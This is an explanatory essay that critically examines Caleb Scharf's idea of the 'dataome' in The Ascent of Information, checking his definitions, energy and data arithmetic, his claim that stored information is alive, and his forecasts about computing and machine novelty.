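# Caleb Scharf's idea of the "dataome" in The Ascent of Information

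## What Scharf means by the dataome

"Dataome" is the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf's name for the information that humans carry through time outside their genes, together with the objects and machines that hold it. It includes cave paintings, printed books, punch cards, family photographs and cloud servers. Scharf modelled the word on "genome". His main claim in *The Ascent of Information* (2021) is that the dataome behaves like a living system in symbiosis with people, meaning a close, lasting relationship that need not always benefit both.

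Scharf trained in physics and took a doctorate in cosmology at Cambridge before he turned to astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. He directed astrobiology at Columbia University from 2005 to 2022, according to NASA's biographical page *Caleb Scharf*. In January 2023, *Caleb Scharf Joins NASA Ames Research Center As Senior Scientist for Astrobiology* (Cowing, 2023) announced his move to the agency's research centre in California.

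### Origin of the idea

In *My 3 Greatest Revelations* (2021), a piece for the magazine Nautilus, Scharf traces the idea of the dataome to a talk he was preparing on the search for intelligent life. He asked himself what intelligent life amounts to on Earth, and first thought of the information people generate. He gave much the same account to Columbia's news service. *The Information We Create Has a Life of Its Own* (Glasberg, 2021) quotes him on the difficulty of deciding what counts as life, intelligence or technology, and on how unusual humans are in keeping so much information outside their bodies.

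The other story opens the book. Scharf took his family to Stratford-upon-Avon, Shakespeare's birthplace. He realized at the grave in Holy Trinity Church that the plays and poems, rather than Shakespeare himself, had brought him to the town. These works had once existed only as electrochemical activity in Shakespeare's brain, and he could not pass them to his children through his DNA. Four centuries later, they and the criticism, films and trinkets derived from them still draw two to three million visitors a year. On a 2022 Santa Fe Institute podcast, *Caleb Scharf on The Ascent of Information*, Scharf called the visit the beginning of his thinking about the dataome, but said he saw its relevance only in retrospect. The anecdote is therefore probably better as an illustration of the idea than as a record of how he developed it.

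Scharf put the word into print in October 2018, in the Nautilus essay *The Selfish Dataome*. The title plays on *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1976 book, which describes genes as the lasting element in evolution and bodies as their temporary carriers. Scharf asked whether people make and protect data for their own benefit, or whether the data that last are the ones that get people to maintain them. *The Ascent of Information*, published three years later, sets this question in a much longer history. Its nine chapters start with "Our eternal data" and "The burden of an idea", include "Genes, memes, and dreams" and "Life made machine", and end with "A universe of dataomes", about the possibility that other planets have them too. Scharf mentions "exodata" and "datasphere" as names he might have used instead of "dataome".

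### What the word covers

Scharf's definitions of the dataome vary a good deal in scope. *My 3 Greatest Revelations* gives the narrowest, "externalized information we generate in symbolic representations", such as drawings, music, books and computer storage. This definition excludes a brick, which represents nothing, and includes a memory only when somebody expresses it.

The book defines the dataome more broadly, as "all of the non-genetic data we carry externally and internally". Scharf includes personal memories, though he notes that most never leave one brain and vanish at death. He also includes memes, Dawkins's term for units of culture that spread by copying from person to person, even if nobody writes them down. The external data includes what is stored in letters, films, hard drives and silicon chips, whether or not anyone consults it. Scharf also finds information in the objects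 that hold data. A book's layout embodies an idea regardless of the words it contains, and a library began as data in an architect's plans.

In the interview with Glasberg, Scharf adds "temporary neural impulses" to the list, so the dataome includes passing thoughts as well as stored memories. He also adds the buildings and machines that support information and encode it in their structure. His summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club extends this to the information in pencils and bricks. On the podcast he also included clothing, the loom that made the cloth and the planning of the cotton crop. *The Origin of Technosignatures*, which he wrote for Scientific American in the summer of 2021, leaves internal information out of its definition and says that any species that encodes external information in technology can have a dataome.

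Scharf's larger claims depend on this boundary. In a 2021 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *We are our data, our data are us*, he describes the dataome as "heritable and evolvable". A book fits that description because people copy it and later readers inherit the copies. A passing neural impulse, or a private memory that dies with its owner, leaves nothing to inherit. Symbiosis also requires two partners, which are easy to tell apart if the dataome lies outside the body. If the dataome includes memories and thoughts, the line between the partners runs through every human brain, and the human partner is only the body without anything it has learned.

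The outer boundary of the dataome is also unclear. Scharf distinguishes the dataome from the technosphere, the physical environment that humans have made or altered. But if the design of a brick counts as part of the dataome, so does almost every manufactured object. His phrase "the information encoded in" such things may be meant to exclude the clay itself, but information needs a physical medium to last, and the resources used to provide that medium are a large part of his argument. A narrow definition counts the resources used for paper, printing and computing, and a wide one adds most of those used in construction and manufacturing.

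The choice of definition also affects what is special about humans. If the dataome includes buildings, there is no obvious reason to exclude termite nests, which also embody a design. A definition based on symbols would exclude them. Scharf treats the difference between humans and other species as one of degree. He accepts that other species have something like a more limited dataome, but says there is no evidence that any of them leaves information as meaningful to later generations as ours. Nearly all his figures concern external records, so the narrower definitions fit his evidence best.

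### Data, information and meaning

Scharf uses a line of Shakespeare to distinguish data from information. The words "all", "the", "world's", "a" and "stage" are data, but they become information when arranged as "All the world's a stage". So data are the recorded symbols or physical states, and information is what they convey to a system that can use them.

The mathematics he draws on uses "information" in a different sense. In the late 1940s Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, worked out how to measure the information in a message by the uncertainty it removes. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

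H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss therefore yields one bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only about 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is seldom a surprise. Shannon called this measure, H, entropy, after the quantity physicists use to measure how many arrangements a piece of matter can take. Scharf regards the two as the same in many respects. He points out that in everyday computing, engineers can use the measure to work out how far a file can shrink before it loses information.

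Shannon's formula does not refer to meaning. A string of random letters contains more Shannon information than a line of *Hamlet* of the same length, because English spelling and grammar make the next letter partly predictable. The Occasional Informationist's *Dataome rising*, a review of the book, notes that Shannon "famously avoided" the subject of meaning.

Scharf's own proposal is biological. On the podcast he said that the most interesting information a living thing can have is information that improves its chances of existing in the future, such as where the next food will be, whether to turn left or right at the end of the street, or when to change its chemistry because winter is coming. Specialists usually speak of "semantic information" here. Scharf deliberately kept the term out of the book, partly to spare readers more jargon and partly because he doubts that anyone can draw a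 firm line between information with meaning and information without it. He thinks whether information has meaning depends on context, and he presents his test of whether it helps a living thing survive as a practical way around the philosophy. He acknowledges that the test has precedents. *Living is information processing* (Farnsworth and Nelson, 2012) had already argued that the information processing in living things has one overall function, to perpetuate itself.

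The test works well for a food source but less well for *Hamlet*. In *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, Scharf replies that art and literature help people understand themselves and steady their emotions, and that this capacity "fits into some grand accounting scheme in the end". This conjecture may be right, but he suggests no way to measure the effect.

It is also unclear whose survival counts. A chain letter may do nothing for the people who receive it and still contain exactly the words that get it copied. Those words mean very little if only organisms count, but they mean a great deal to the dataome if it is itself alive. Scharf's account of meaning therefore cannot show that the dataome is alive, because applying the account requires already knowing whether it is.

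### The energy cost of Shakespeare

Scharf uses Shakespeare to show that information required physical resources long before computers. In his 2018 essay, he starts with the 37 plays, which contain 835,997 words, and an estimate that publishers have produced 2 to 4 billion copies of Shakespeare's plays and other writings. People have picked up, carried and reshelved those copies for four hundred years, using perhaps a few joules each time. (One joule is about the energy needed to raise a small apple by a metre.) Scharf calculates that this lifting, which is only a small part of what Shakespeare's works have required, has taken "well over 4 trillion Joules".

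Scharf does not give the intermediate steps, but they can be reconstructed. Spread over 4 billion copies, 4 trillion joules comes to 1,000 joules a copy, or a little over 300 lifts at three joules each. With 2 billion copies, the number of lifts per copy doubles. The energy per lift is reasonable, since raising a half-kilogram book by half a metre takes about 2.5 joules. The number of lifts is harder to justify, because a school copy might well be lifted several hundred times over its life, but a presentation volume may hardly leave the shelf. The total is a guess at the order of magnitude, and Scharf introduces it with "it's possible that".

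Scharf's coal equivalent looks too high. He compares the lifting to burning "several hundred thousand kilograms of coal", but at ordinary heating values of 24 to 30 million joules per kilogram, 4 trillion joules corresponds to roughly 130 to 170 tonnes. His own figures for paper give a similar result. He says making paper uses 28,000 joules per gram, and he equates a page with about 5 grams of coal. A sheet of office paper also weighs about 5 grams, so his coal must contain 28 million joules per kilogram, which gives 143 tonnes. A power station turns only a third or so of coal's heat into electricity, and allowing for that loss would raise the answer to several hundred tonnes, but he writes only of combustion.

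Scharf makes another slip in his figures for paper. He reports that American papermakers used about 2,400 trillion British thermal units in 2006 to make 99.5 million tons of pulp and paper products, and he converts this to "4 million trillion trillion trillion Joules". The correct conversion is about 2.5 million trillion. His figure of 28,000 joules per gram is right, however, so making one sheet takes 140,000 joules, which is 140 times the energy of lifting an entire copy throughout its life. Scharf estimates that the copies used hundreds of billions of sheets. A one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy for all the lifting in little more than an hour, but making the sheets at modern American rates would have taken thousands of times more. Scharf does say that paper, printing and transport add to the total energy, but they account for almost all of it.

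### The daily volume of data

Scharf usually puts the amount of new data now produced each day at 2.5 quintillion (billion billion) bytes. This is 2.5 exabytes, or 20 quintillion bits at eight bits to the byte. The publisher's description of the book gives the figure in bits. Booklist, a review magazine for libraries, mistakenly gives it as 20 quintillion bytes, which is eight times too high. On the podcast, Scharf himself said 2.5 quintillion bits, an eighth of his usual figure. He added that this was something like a trillion times Shakespeare's output, which is roughly right only if the unit is bytes. At 5 bytes a word, the plays fill about 4 million bytes, so 2.5 quintillion bytes would hold them some 600 billion times.

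Scharf's figure for data output is uncertain even in the right units. In *My 3 Greatest Revelations* he gives 2,000 exabytes a year, or about 5.5 a day. Two months later, in the Los Angeles Times, he gave 2.5 a day, the same figure he had used in 2018, although he says that output is growing exponentially. He credits the lower figure only to "some accounts". Much of the total consists of what he calls fleeting records, such as web searches and air traffic data, which people do not carry through time in any strong sense.

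Scharf compares this output with two other quantities, the first of which is DNA. He wrote in 2018 that humans generate far more usable information than their combined genetic material encodes. A caption to the essay puts a human genome at about two CDs, or 1.4 billion bytes. One genome for each of the roughly 7.6 billion people then alive comes to less than 11 exabytes. The world's data output would pass that in about four days. Human genomes are also nearly identical, so the amount of distinct genetic information is far smaller. The claim therefore holds for the volume of data, but a byte count doesn't show how much of that data anyone could use.

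The other comparison is more striking, and Scharf repeated it in several places in 2021: people generate more data each day than all the words humans have ever spoken. His own figures do not support this. If 117 billion people have ever lived, and they spoke 16,000 words a day for 20 years on average (a low number, to allow for the many who died in childhood), their words would take up about 68 exabytes as text, at 5 bytes a word. That is 27 days of data at 2.5 exabytes a day, or 12 days at his higher rate. Different assumptions would change the total, but it would have to be much smaller for the claim to hold. Even at one byte a word, the total is nearly 14 exabytes, and storing speech as sound instead of text would make it much larger. At 5 bytes a word, 2.5 exabytes would be enough only if the average person had spoken for less than nine months in a lifetime. The claim would be true if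 people produced about 25,000 exabytes a year, more than twelve times the figure that Scharf gave alongside it.

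## Whether the dataome is alive

Scharf's argument that the dataome is a living system starts with genes. He writes in the Los Angeles Times that they consist of organic molecules, but "underneath they are all about information". His opinion piece *We Are the Aliens*, published shortly before the book, extends Dawkins's idea of the selfish gene to information of any kind. On this view, the material in which information survives matters little, and ink or silicon could serve as well as DNA.

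Scharf then argues that the dataome behaves much like genetic information. People inherit it, and Scharf points out that he can read an intact thousand-year-old text. It varies, as when writers turn books into films or clerks move paper archives into databases. It expands into new niches, such as social media, which Scharf calls "an evolutionary outburst" in the interview with Glasberg. It also takes in energy and raw materials. Scharf concludes that the dataome has "all the hallmarks of a living system".

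Even if all living things carry inherited information, it doesn't follow that all inherited information is alive, so the argument needs a stronger premise than that life depends on information. Farnsworth and Nelson argue that living is information processing, at every level from molecules to the global ecosystem, and that biochemistry is how life embodies the information. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to exclude the dataome in advance. Scharf told Glasberg something similar, that life is "what happens to matter when information takes control". But this view is a proposal about how to use the word "life", and it leaves open whether the dataome perpetuates itself or people perpetuate it.

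### The origin event

In Scientific American, Scharf compares the arrival of a dataome with the origin of life. He describes both as the successful encoding of "self-propagating, evolving information" in some material, and argues that both restructure a planet by changing how it uses energy and what its air and oceans contain. He accepts that the dataome differs in carrying out much of its function through another living system, humans. In his summary of the book, he replies that this already happens in nature, as when people selectively breed plants and animals or some ants farm fungus.

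Scharf dates the event to about 200,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* emerged with a dataome of language, tools and cave paintings. He calls it the first new thing on Earth since life began. The date is hard to support because stone tools are more than two million years older than our species, and the oldest known cave paintings are less than 100,000 years old. Language might have started about 200,000 years ago, but there is no direct evidence of this because speech doesn't fossilize.

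It is also unclear whether the dataome had a separate origin. According to The Occasional Informationist, the book traces the dataome's roots to the first biological replicators and sensory mechanisms, which suggests that it developed gradually out of life. The first organisms had no living host to rely on, so a closer parallel would be a new parasite or domesticated crop, which arises within a living world and depends on it.

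### Symbiosis and conflicting interests

Scharf mainly compares our relationship with the dataome to our relationship with the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the human body. By his figures, humans have roughly 30,000 genes and carry perhaps 200 million microbial ones. We can't survive without these microbes, but he suggests that they may also lead us to behave in ways that are unhealthy in the long term. In Nautilus he described the relationship in reverse, with the microbes carrying humans through time and using energy to support them. He has also compared it to the relationship between clownfish and sea anemones. The fish shelters among the anemone's stinging tentacles and drives off animals that would eat them. The Occasional Informationist reports that the book goes further and suggests that humans and their dataome may form a holobiont, a host organism together with all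 its microbes.

In each of these comparisons, biologists already know that both partners are alive. Mutual dependence is not enough to show this. A pacemaker keeps its wearer alive and would not exist without people to build it, but nobody regards the two as symbiotic partners. Describing the dataome as a symbiont therefore cannot support the claim that it is alive, because symbiosis is a relationship between living things.

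The comparisons are more useful for explaining how interests could diverge. In evolutionary biology, an organism's interests are whatever helps it survive and reproduce. Two partners can both gain from living together and still conflict over the burdens, which Scharf calls an "uneasy Darwinian balance". His main example is growth. In Darwinian terms, he argues, more data is a success for the dataome even if it consists of cat videos and pictures of sandwiches, but the energy the dataome uses damages the environment that people depend on. None of this requires the dataome to have intentions. The phrase "its own goals and needs" comes from the introduction to Glasberg's interview, whereas Scharf, in his answer, refers to "its own evolutionary imperatives".

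In 2018 Scharf had described the same cat pictures as a possible disease. He wrote that undifferentiated, exponential growth of low-value data "suggests that data can get cancer". He suggested treating this with a credit scheme for purging junk, modelled on payments to households that feed solar power into the grid, and with services that, like Snapchat, make data loss a feature. He thought the relationship between people and their data might be the only symbiosis in nature that one partner consciously managed. But farmers have consciously managed crops and livestock for thousands of years, and Scharf himself later used selective breeding as a comparison.

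Scharf's comparison of junk data to cancer conflicts with his later account. Cancer harms the body it grows in, so the comparison implies that junk data is bad for the dataome, yet by 2021 Scharf saw the same growth as good for it. Both can be true if selection acts on the dataome's parts. Tumour cells compete as individual cells, so they multiply despite harming the body, and a catchy video could likewise spread without benefiting the rest of the dataome. But in that case the interests belong to the video, and the dataome as a whole may have none.

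### Extended phenotype, memes or external memory

Several other theories can describe the same facts without positing a new form of life. One is that the dataome is an extended phenotype, Dawkins's term for effects of genes beyond the body, such as a beaver's dam. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (2022) defines this broadly as any change an organism makes to its environment that may influence its reproductive success, which includes a bird's nest. Natural selection favours birds that build successful nests, and nest building evolves if the capacity for it is heritable. On this view, libraries and phones are also extended phenotypes, though much more elaborate than nests.

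Scharf replied on the Santa Fe Institute podcast that the dataome is more than an extended phenotype "because of its dynamism". Termites' nests are also a burden to them, he said, but show nothing like the exponential growth of human data. This does not settle the matter, because growth rate plays no part in the definition, and a termite population that grew exponentially would build exponentially more nests. Things that are not alive, such as savings at compound interest, can also grow exponentially.

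The source of the growth matters more than its speed. In a population of bacteria with plenty of food, every cell can produce more cells, so the rate of increase is proportional to the number N already there:

dN/dt = rN

where r is the growth rate per cell. The volume of data could follow the same curve simply because the number of people and devices making records rose exponentially, even if no record ever gave rise to another. Some data does descend from earlier data, such as backups and the "data about data itself" that Scharf mentions in the Los Angeles Times. A new photograph or temperature reading does not. The total volume cannot show how much of the growth is reproduction.

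Scharf also gives two different dates for the start of the dataome's growth. In his summary of the book, he says it has grown exponentially since our species emerged, but in *My 3 Greatest Revelations* he says it started growing when people could mass-produce books. If rapid growth is what distinguishes the dataome from an extended phenotype, and printing started that growth, then the dataome was only an extended phenotype for more than 99 per cent of its history.

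Genes provide a better reason to doubt that the dataome is an extended phenotype. *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* (2026) explains that selection acts on nests and dams by favouring the genetic variants responsible for them. No genetic variant accounts for the difference between *Hamlet* and *Macbeth*. Shakespeare's last direct descendant, his granddaughter, died in 1670, and publishers have kept printing his plays since, so the plays' success is no longer connected to that of his genes. Scharf probably has this independence in mind when he describes great works of literature as parts of a "budded-off extended human phenotype".

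But something can be independent of its maker's genes, and even affect its maker's evolution, without being alive. In *The extended phenotype(s)*, Wells compares Dawkins's idea with niche construction theory, which treats artefacts as part of their builders' environment, where they can exert selective pressure on the builders and their descendants. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people who could digest milk as adults, and explaining this doesn't require treating dairies as alive. The dataome could likewise have "insinuated itself into our most basic survival needs", as Scharf writes in a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly, and still be only part of our environment.

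Memes fit Scharf's argument more closely. Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, regards them as the second replicator, after genes. On this view, ideas and texts could spread because they are good at getting copied, whether or not they help people. Scharf replies that great works "aren't just memes", since they have their own processes and can put pressure on their surroundings to ensure their survival. This may not separate them from memes, because any successful replicator has effects that help it spread. The comparison with memes also leaves a gap in the case that the dataome is alive. Blackmore explains that Dawkins distinguished the replicator, which is the information that gets copied, from the vehicle that carries it. A gene on its own is a replicator but not an organism, so if texts are the equivalent of genes, Scharf still has to say what in the dataome is the equivalent of a body.

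The remaining alternative is that the dataome is a memory people build and use for their own ends. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as an external memory that lets societies reuse solutions instead of working them out again, and digital storage as its latest expansion. On this view, people accept the burden of maintaining the dataome because stored knowledge is worth having. This readily explains why they gave up punch cards, which Scharf says were less flexible and efficient than electronic storage.

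Junk data and compulsive scrolling are harder to explain as useful memory, but conflicts of interest between people account for much of both. Scharf himself said on the podcast that companies' algorithms encourage scrolling because "other people are trying to make a living". If a user loses an evening and an advertiser gains a customer, the explanation doesn't require the data to have interests too. External memory and ordinary conflicts of interest are the simplest explanation for most of Scharf's examples.

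### The test of natural selection

Scharf's case would be stronger if the dataome itself evolved by natural selection. Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning (2024), in *Evolution at the Origins of Life?*, quote three conditions for this from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must inherit that advantage or disadvantage from their parents. Lewontin did not require any particular material, which helps Scharf's case. Heredity need not be genetic either. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (2017) describes the view that social learning can serve the same function as genetic inheritance.

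The dataome as a whole does not meet these conditions. There is only one on Earth, so it has no population to vary, and it has grown but had no offspring. Scharf could answer that the same is true of the biosphere, which nobody calls lifeless. The fairest reading of his usual phrase, "living system", may be that the dataome is alive in the way a biosphere is. But a biosphere has no evolutionary interests of its own. The organisms in it do, and their interests often conflict. Scharf's account of symbiosis needs the dataome to be a single partner whose interests can differ from ours, and in the Los Angeles Times he does describe it as a "kind of organism".

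Individual texts and files are better candidates. A copied text has a parent, unlike many social institutions. Schoenmakers and colleagues report that theories of evolving business firms have faced the objection that firms do not reproduce or share descent as organisms do. Before printing, scribes passed on the mistakes in the manuscripts they copied, and scholars still use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Copied manuscripts therefore show both variation and heredity, but it is much less clear that a typical mistake affected how often people copied a manuscript.

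Scharf's own examples have the same weakness. Natural selection needs variation and heredity in the same line of descent, and the variation has to affect how many copies follow. The intact thousand-year-old text shows heredity with hardly any variation. The film of a play differs from the play in many ways, but a screenwriter made the changes deliberately, and the film is not a copy of the play.

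A more general objection is that people often don't copy culture. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argues that a chain of causes can connect very similar cultural items without memetic inheritance. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student who takes notes from a lecturer and uses prior knowledge to correct a spelling mistake. Similarly, a child learning the word "red" does not treat the first sample as the standard, because human colour vision guides learners towards much the same typical red. The word's meaning stays stable because people reconstruct it in similar ways. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that cultural transmission relies mainly on abilities such as argument and selective trust, which may not have evolved to reproduce ideas faithfully.

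An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows why this matters. Let z be some measurable trait of an item, such as the length of a story, let w be the number of copies the item leaves, and let Δz be the average difference between the item and its copies. The average value of the trait then changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where z̄ and w̄ are averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection: it is positive if items with more of the trait leave more copies. The expectation, E(wΔz), measures changes made during copying.

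Suppose a story circulates in equal numbers of 200-word and 400-word versions, so the average length is 300 words. If people repeat each short version three times and each long version once, word for word, the average falls to 250 words through selection alone. If they repeat both equally often but leave out 50 words each time, the average also falls to 250, without selection. Someone who saw only the average length before and after could not tell which had happened. Similarly, the move from archives to databases shows that the dataome has changed, but not that selection changed it.

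Sperber's objection is less damaging for external records, because printing presses and computers do copy. The narrower definitions of the dataome therefore give Scharf a stronger case for heredity, although people still decide what to print and share. Schoenmakers and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that some populations are more Darwinian than others. Chain letters, for example, are probably more Darwinian than tax records. Anyone can define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include culture, as *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) points out, so the more important question is whether doing so is useful.

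### Dependence on people

A common definition of life, drawn up by a NASA panel in the 1990s, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Scharf could fairly reject the word "chemical", since it may only reflect the one kind of life we know. "Self-sustaining" is a bigger problem, because an organism uses energy to rebuild its own parts, while data centres use energy but rely on people to build and repair them. If the system included people, it would sustain itself, but only because people are alive.

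Dependence on people does not by itself rule out the dataome being alive. Some bacteria, which everyone accepts as alive, cannot multiply outside a host's cells. Viruses also reproduce only inside host cells and have no metabolism of their own, and biologists disagree about whether they are alive. A virus's genes cause the cell to make more viruses, and changes in those genes affect how well this works. The contents of computer viruses and chain letters get them copied in much the same way. But a tax record's contents do nothing to get it copied, and officials copy it for reasons of their own. The comparison with viruses therefore helps the case that a few items in the dataome are alive, but not that the whole dataome is.

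Scharf's comparison with fungus-farming ants has a similar limit. It shows that a living thing can reproduce with another species' help. But biologists count the fungus as alive because it also feeds, grows and repairs its own cells. The ants' nest also depends on the ants but is not alive.

Claidière and colleagues make a comparison closer to Scharf's, likening cultural items to pathogens, which may evolve together with their hosts. But they also point out that some behaviour is contagious without any pathogen, because seeing it in one person triggers a disposition that others already have. Laughter spreads this way. A popular video may spread more like laughter than like influenza. If so, its rapid spread is evidence of people's existing dispositions, not of a second living thing.

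Scharf admits some uncertainty, and on the podcast he called much of his thinking on the subject "still very simplistic". In a passage from the book that The Occasional Informationist quotes, he warns against "overinterpreting similarities between phenomena when those similarities could just be superficial" and asks how we could find out the truth. One way to start would be to follow many versions of the same text or video and see whether some consistently spread further without being more useful or enjoyable to anyone.

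## Where computing and AI fit

### The cost of computing

For Scharf, computing is the latest way of storing the dataome, and the one that uses the most resources. This use was easier to see when punch cards stored data as patterns of holes in stiff paper. Scharf said on the Santa Fe Institute podcast that American companies made about 200 billion cards a year at the peak in the mid-1960s. A standard card held 80 characters, so a year's supply could hold at most 16 trillion bytes, which now fits on one large hard drive.

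In the Los Angeles Times, Scharf suggests that punch cards may have used up to 10 per cent of the energy the United States got from coal. This looks about a hundred times too high. By his own figures, making a gram of paper takes about as much energy as burning a gram of coal releases. A card weighed roughly 2.4 grams, so making the cards took as much energy as burning about 480,000 tonnes of coal a year, while the country burned more than 400 million tonnes. The energy used to punch and sort the cards is unlikely to account for the difference.

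Chips also take far more material to make than they contain. Scharf (2022), in *The rule of information*, cites a 2002 estimate that making a two-gram memory chip takes 1.7 kilograms of fuel and chemicals. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are energy-intensive by design, because computers compete to solve puzzles that get harder as more computing power is added. Scharf puts the energy and resources that go into digital data at about the metabolism of 700 million people. At 100 watts each, that is about 610 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the world's electricity. This is plausible, given that the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts data centres' electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, excluding networks and personal devices.

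Scharf's forecasts are harder to defend, partly because they differ. His summary of the book says computing and storage could pass today's global electricity use in as little as 14 years, or by 2035. The Los Angeles Times article gives 20 years, and his Nautilus interview gives 20 to 40. *The rule of information* predicts that by 2040 computing will need more energy than the world currently produces, which is a much stronger claim because the world produces about six times as much energy as electricity.

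The 2040 date comes from *Rebooting the IT Revolution*, a 2015 report by two American semiconductor industry bodies. The report assumed that each operation on a bit would keep using as much energy as it did in mainstream systems at the time, and argued for research to reduce that energy. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035, whereas the world generated about 28,000 in 2021. To reach 28,000 by 2035, data centres' electricity use would have to grow by 47 per cent a year from 2024. It has grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017, and at that rate would reach 28,000 around 2061, the end of Scharf's range.

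In Nautilus in 2018, Scharf proposed services that let data expire and credits for purging junk data. These would mainly save storage, which uses only about 5 per cent of a data centre's electricity by the agency's figures, compared with some 60 per cent for servers. It is also hard to know which data to purge. Scharf himself describes an ancient merchant's clay tablets, whose dull notes on stock let archaeologists reconstruct lost trade routes thousands of years later. More efficient software, which he also recommends, looks more promising. In 2022 the developers of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent by replacing its puzzle-solving competition.

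### A singularity in the past

Futurists use "singularity" to mean the point when technology transforms life beyond recognition, usually because machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. Scharf argues that the real singularity was the arrival of the dataome some 200,000 years ago, and on the podcast he called human transcendence "old news". In his account, computing and AI are later parts of the same process.

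One of his reasons is that an exponential curve can look like a sudden transition. He is right, because the point where the curve seems to turn upward depends only on the scale of the axes. A true mathematical singularity needs faster growth. For example, if dN/dt is proportional to N² instead of N, N becomes infinite at a finite date. So nobody can infer a future or past singularity from an exponential curve.

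The dataome has not followed a single exponential curve. If humans produced one byte a year 200,000 years ago and now produce Scharf's 2,000 exabytes a year, output has doubled only 71 times, or about once every 2,800 years. But the 20 to 30 per cent annual growth in storage capacity that he cites in *The rule of information* means a doubling roughly every three years. Growth must therefore have sped up enormously, and the later changes may matter as much as the start. Scharf partly conceded this on the podcast. When his host mentioned the statistician Cosma Shalizi's argument that the singularity was over by 1918, after the industrial revolution, Scharf replied that this "may well be a better sort of point of reference".

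In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) cite an estimate that the flow of information through technology will exceed the flow through the biosphere in about 90 years.

On Scharf's account, life began about four billion years ago and the dataome much later, so there is no obvious reason why a third transformation of the same kind could not follow. People who expect a singularity from AI usually think it will happen because machines will design their own successors, which books and punch cards could not do. AI can be continuous with writing, as Scharf says, and still do something that writing never did.

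### Humans as mitochondria

In 2018 Scharf wrote that humans may now be a "supporting organelle" for their data. Mitochondria, for example, are organelles that supply most of the energy in complex cells. They descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell more than a billion years ago (endosymbiosis). By 2021 Scharf's suggestion had become a prediction. In his summary of the book, he writes that humans will be "the engines of invention and novelty", and that the dataome, or "machine world", will preserve them for that role. He argues that natural selection will bring this about without anyone having to decide it.

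On the podcast, Scharf reasoned that thinking takes energy and that people already leave navigation and factual memory to their phones. These abilities may erode, much as mitochondria lost genes they no longer needed. Novelty is still very difficult for machines, but Scharf thinks even the least creative person produces it constantly, for example by tripping over a shoelace. He called all this "pretty outrageous", and it assumes that the dataome's energy needs don't ruin the planet first.

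One difficulty is that mitochondria lost genes, which is an inherited change, whereas a driver who stops reading maps loses a skill that any child can still learn. For navigation to erode in the way Scharf describes, people who were worse at it would have to leave at least as many descendants as people who were better at it, over many generations. The skills may also be changing more than shrinking. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of natural and artificial minds, cites evidence that people who rely on external memory and algorithms shift their effort towards monitoring and judgement.

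Mitochondria are also a less reassuring precedent than Scharf suggests. He says complex life has preserved them with few genetic changes, but human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while their free-living ancestors probably had thousands. In mammals, mitochondrial DNA also changes faster than nuclear DNA. Cells have kept a useful function but discarded or relocated most of the original organism's genes.

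Preservation is not guaranteed either. In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016), Karnkowska and colleagues described a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut that has no mitochondria. Its ancestors had them, but it makes energy by other means and uses genes acquired from bacteria to do the organelle's other essential job. If humans are the dataome's mitochondria, they are safe only while nothing else can do what they do.

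The shoelace example makes human novelty look easier to replace than Scharf intends. A random number generator easily produces unpredictable results, but useful new ideas are much rarer. Scharf suggests that remembering too much may get in the way, because someone who recalls an old solution won't look for a new one. That must sometimes happen, but people usually need to remember a good deal about a field, such as physics, to have useful new ideas in it.

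### Whether machines can supply novelty

Scharf's prediction depends on machines being unable to take over this role, and he gives two reasons for thinking they can't. On the podcast he said he suspected that machine learning was "very good at assembling complicated correlations" in things like language and images, but not original. In his summary of the book he says that nobody has built an open-ended system, one that keeps innovating without end and can "think of the next problem to solve" as well as solve the present one. He calls open-endedness the "last grand challenge" of computing, a phrase from a 2017 essay by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros.

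The suspicion about originality has not held up. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neither problem had an existing answer for a model to reproduce. The models may well have combined known techniques in new ways, as mathematicians also do.

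Solving problems that Erdős and Riemann posed is different from open-endedness, which also involves choosing the problems. Solving does require some of that choice, because someone or something has to decide which smaller claims in a long proof are worth proving. But the solver can judge those claims by whether they help reach the final goal, and a computer can check the finished proof. Neither aid is available when choosing the next research question.

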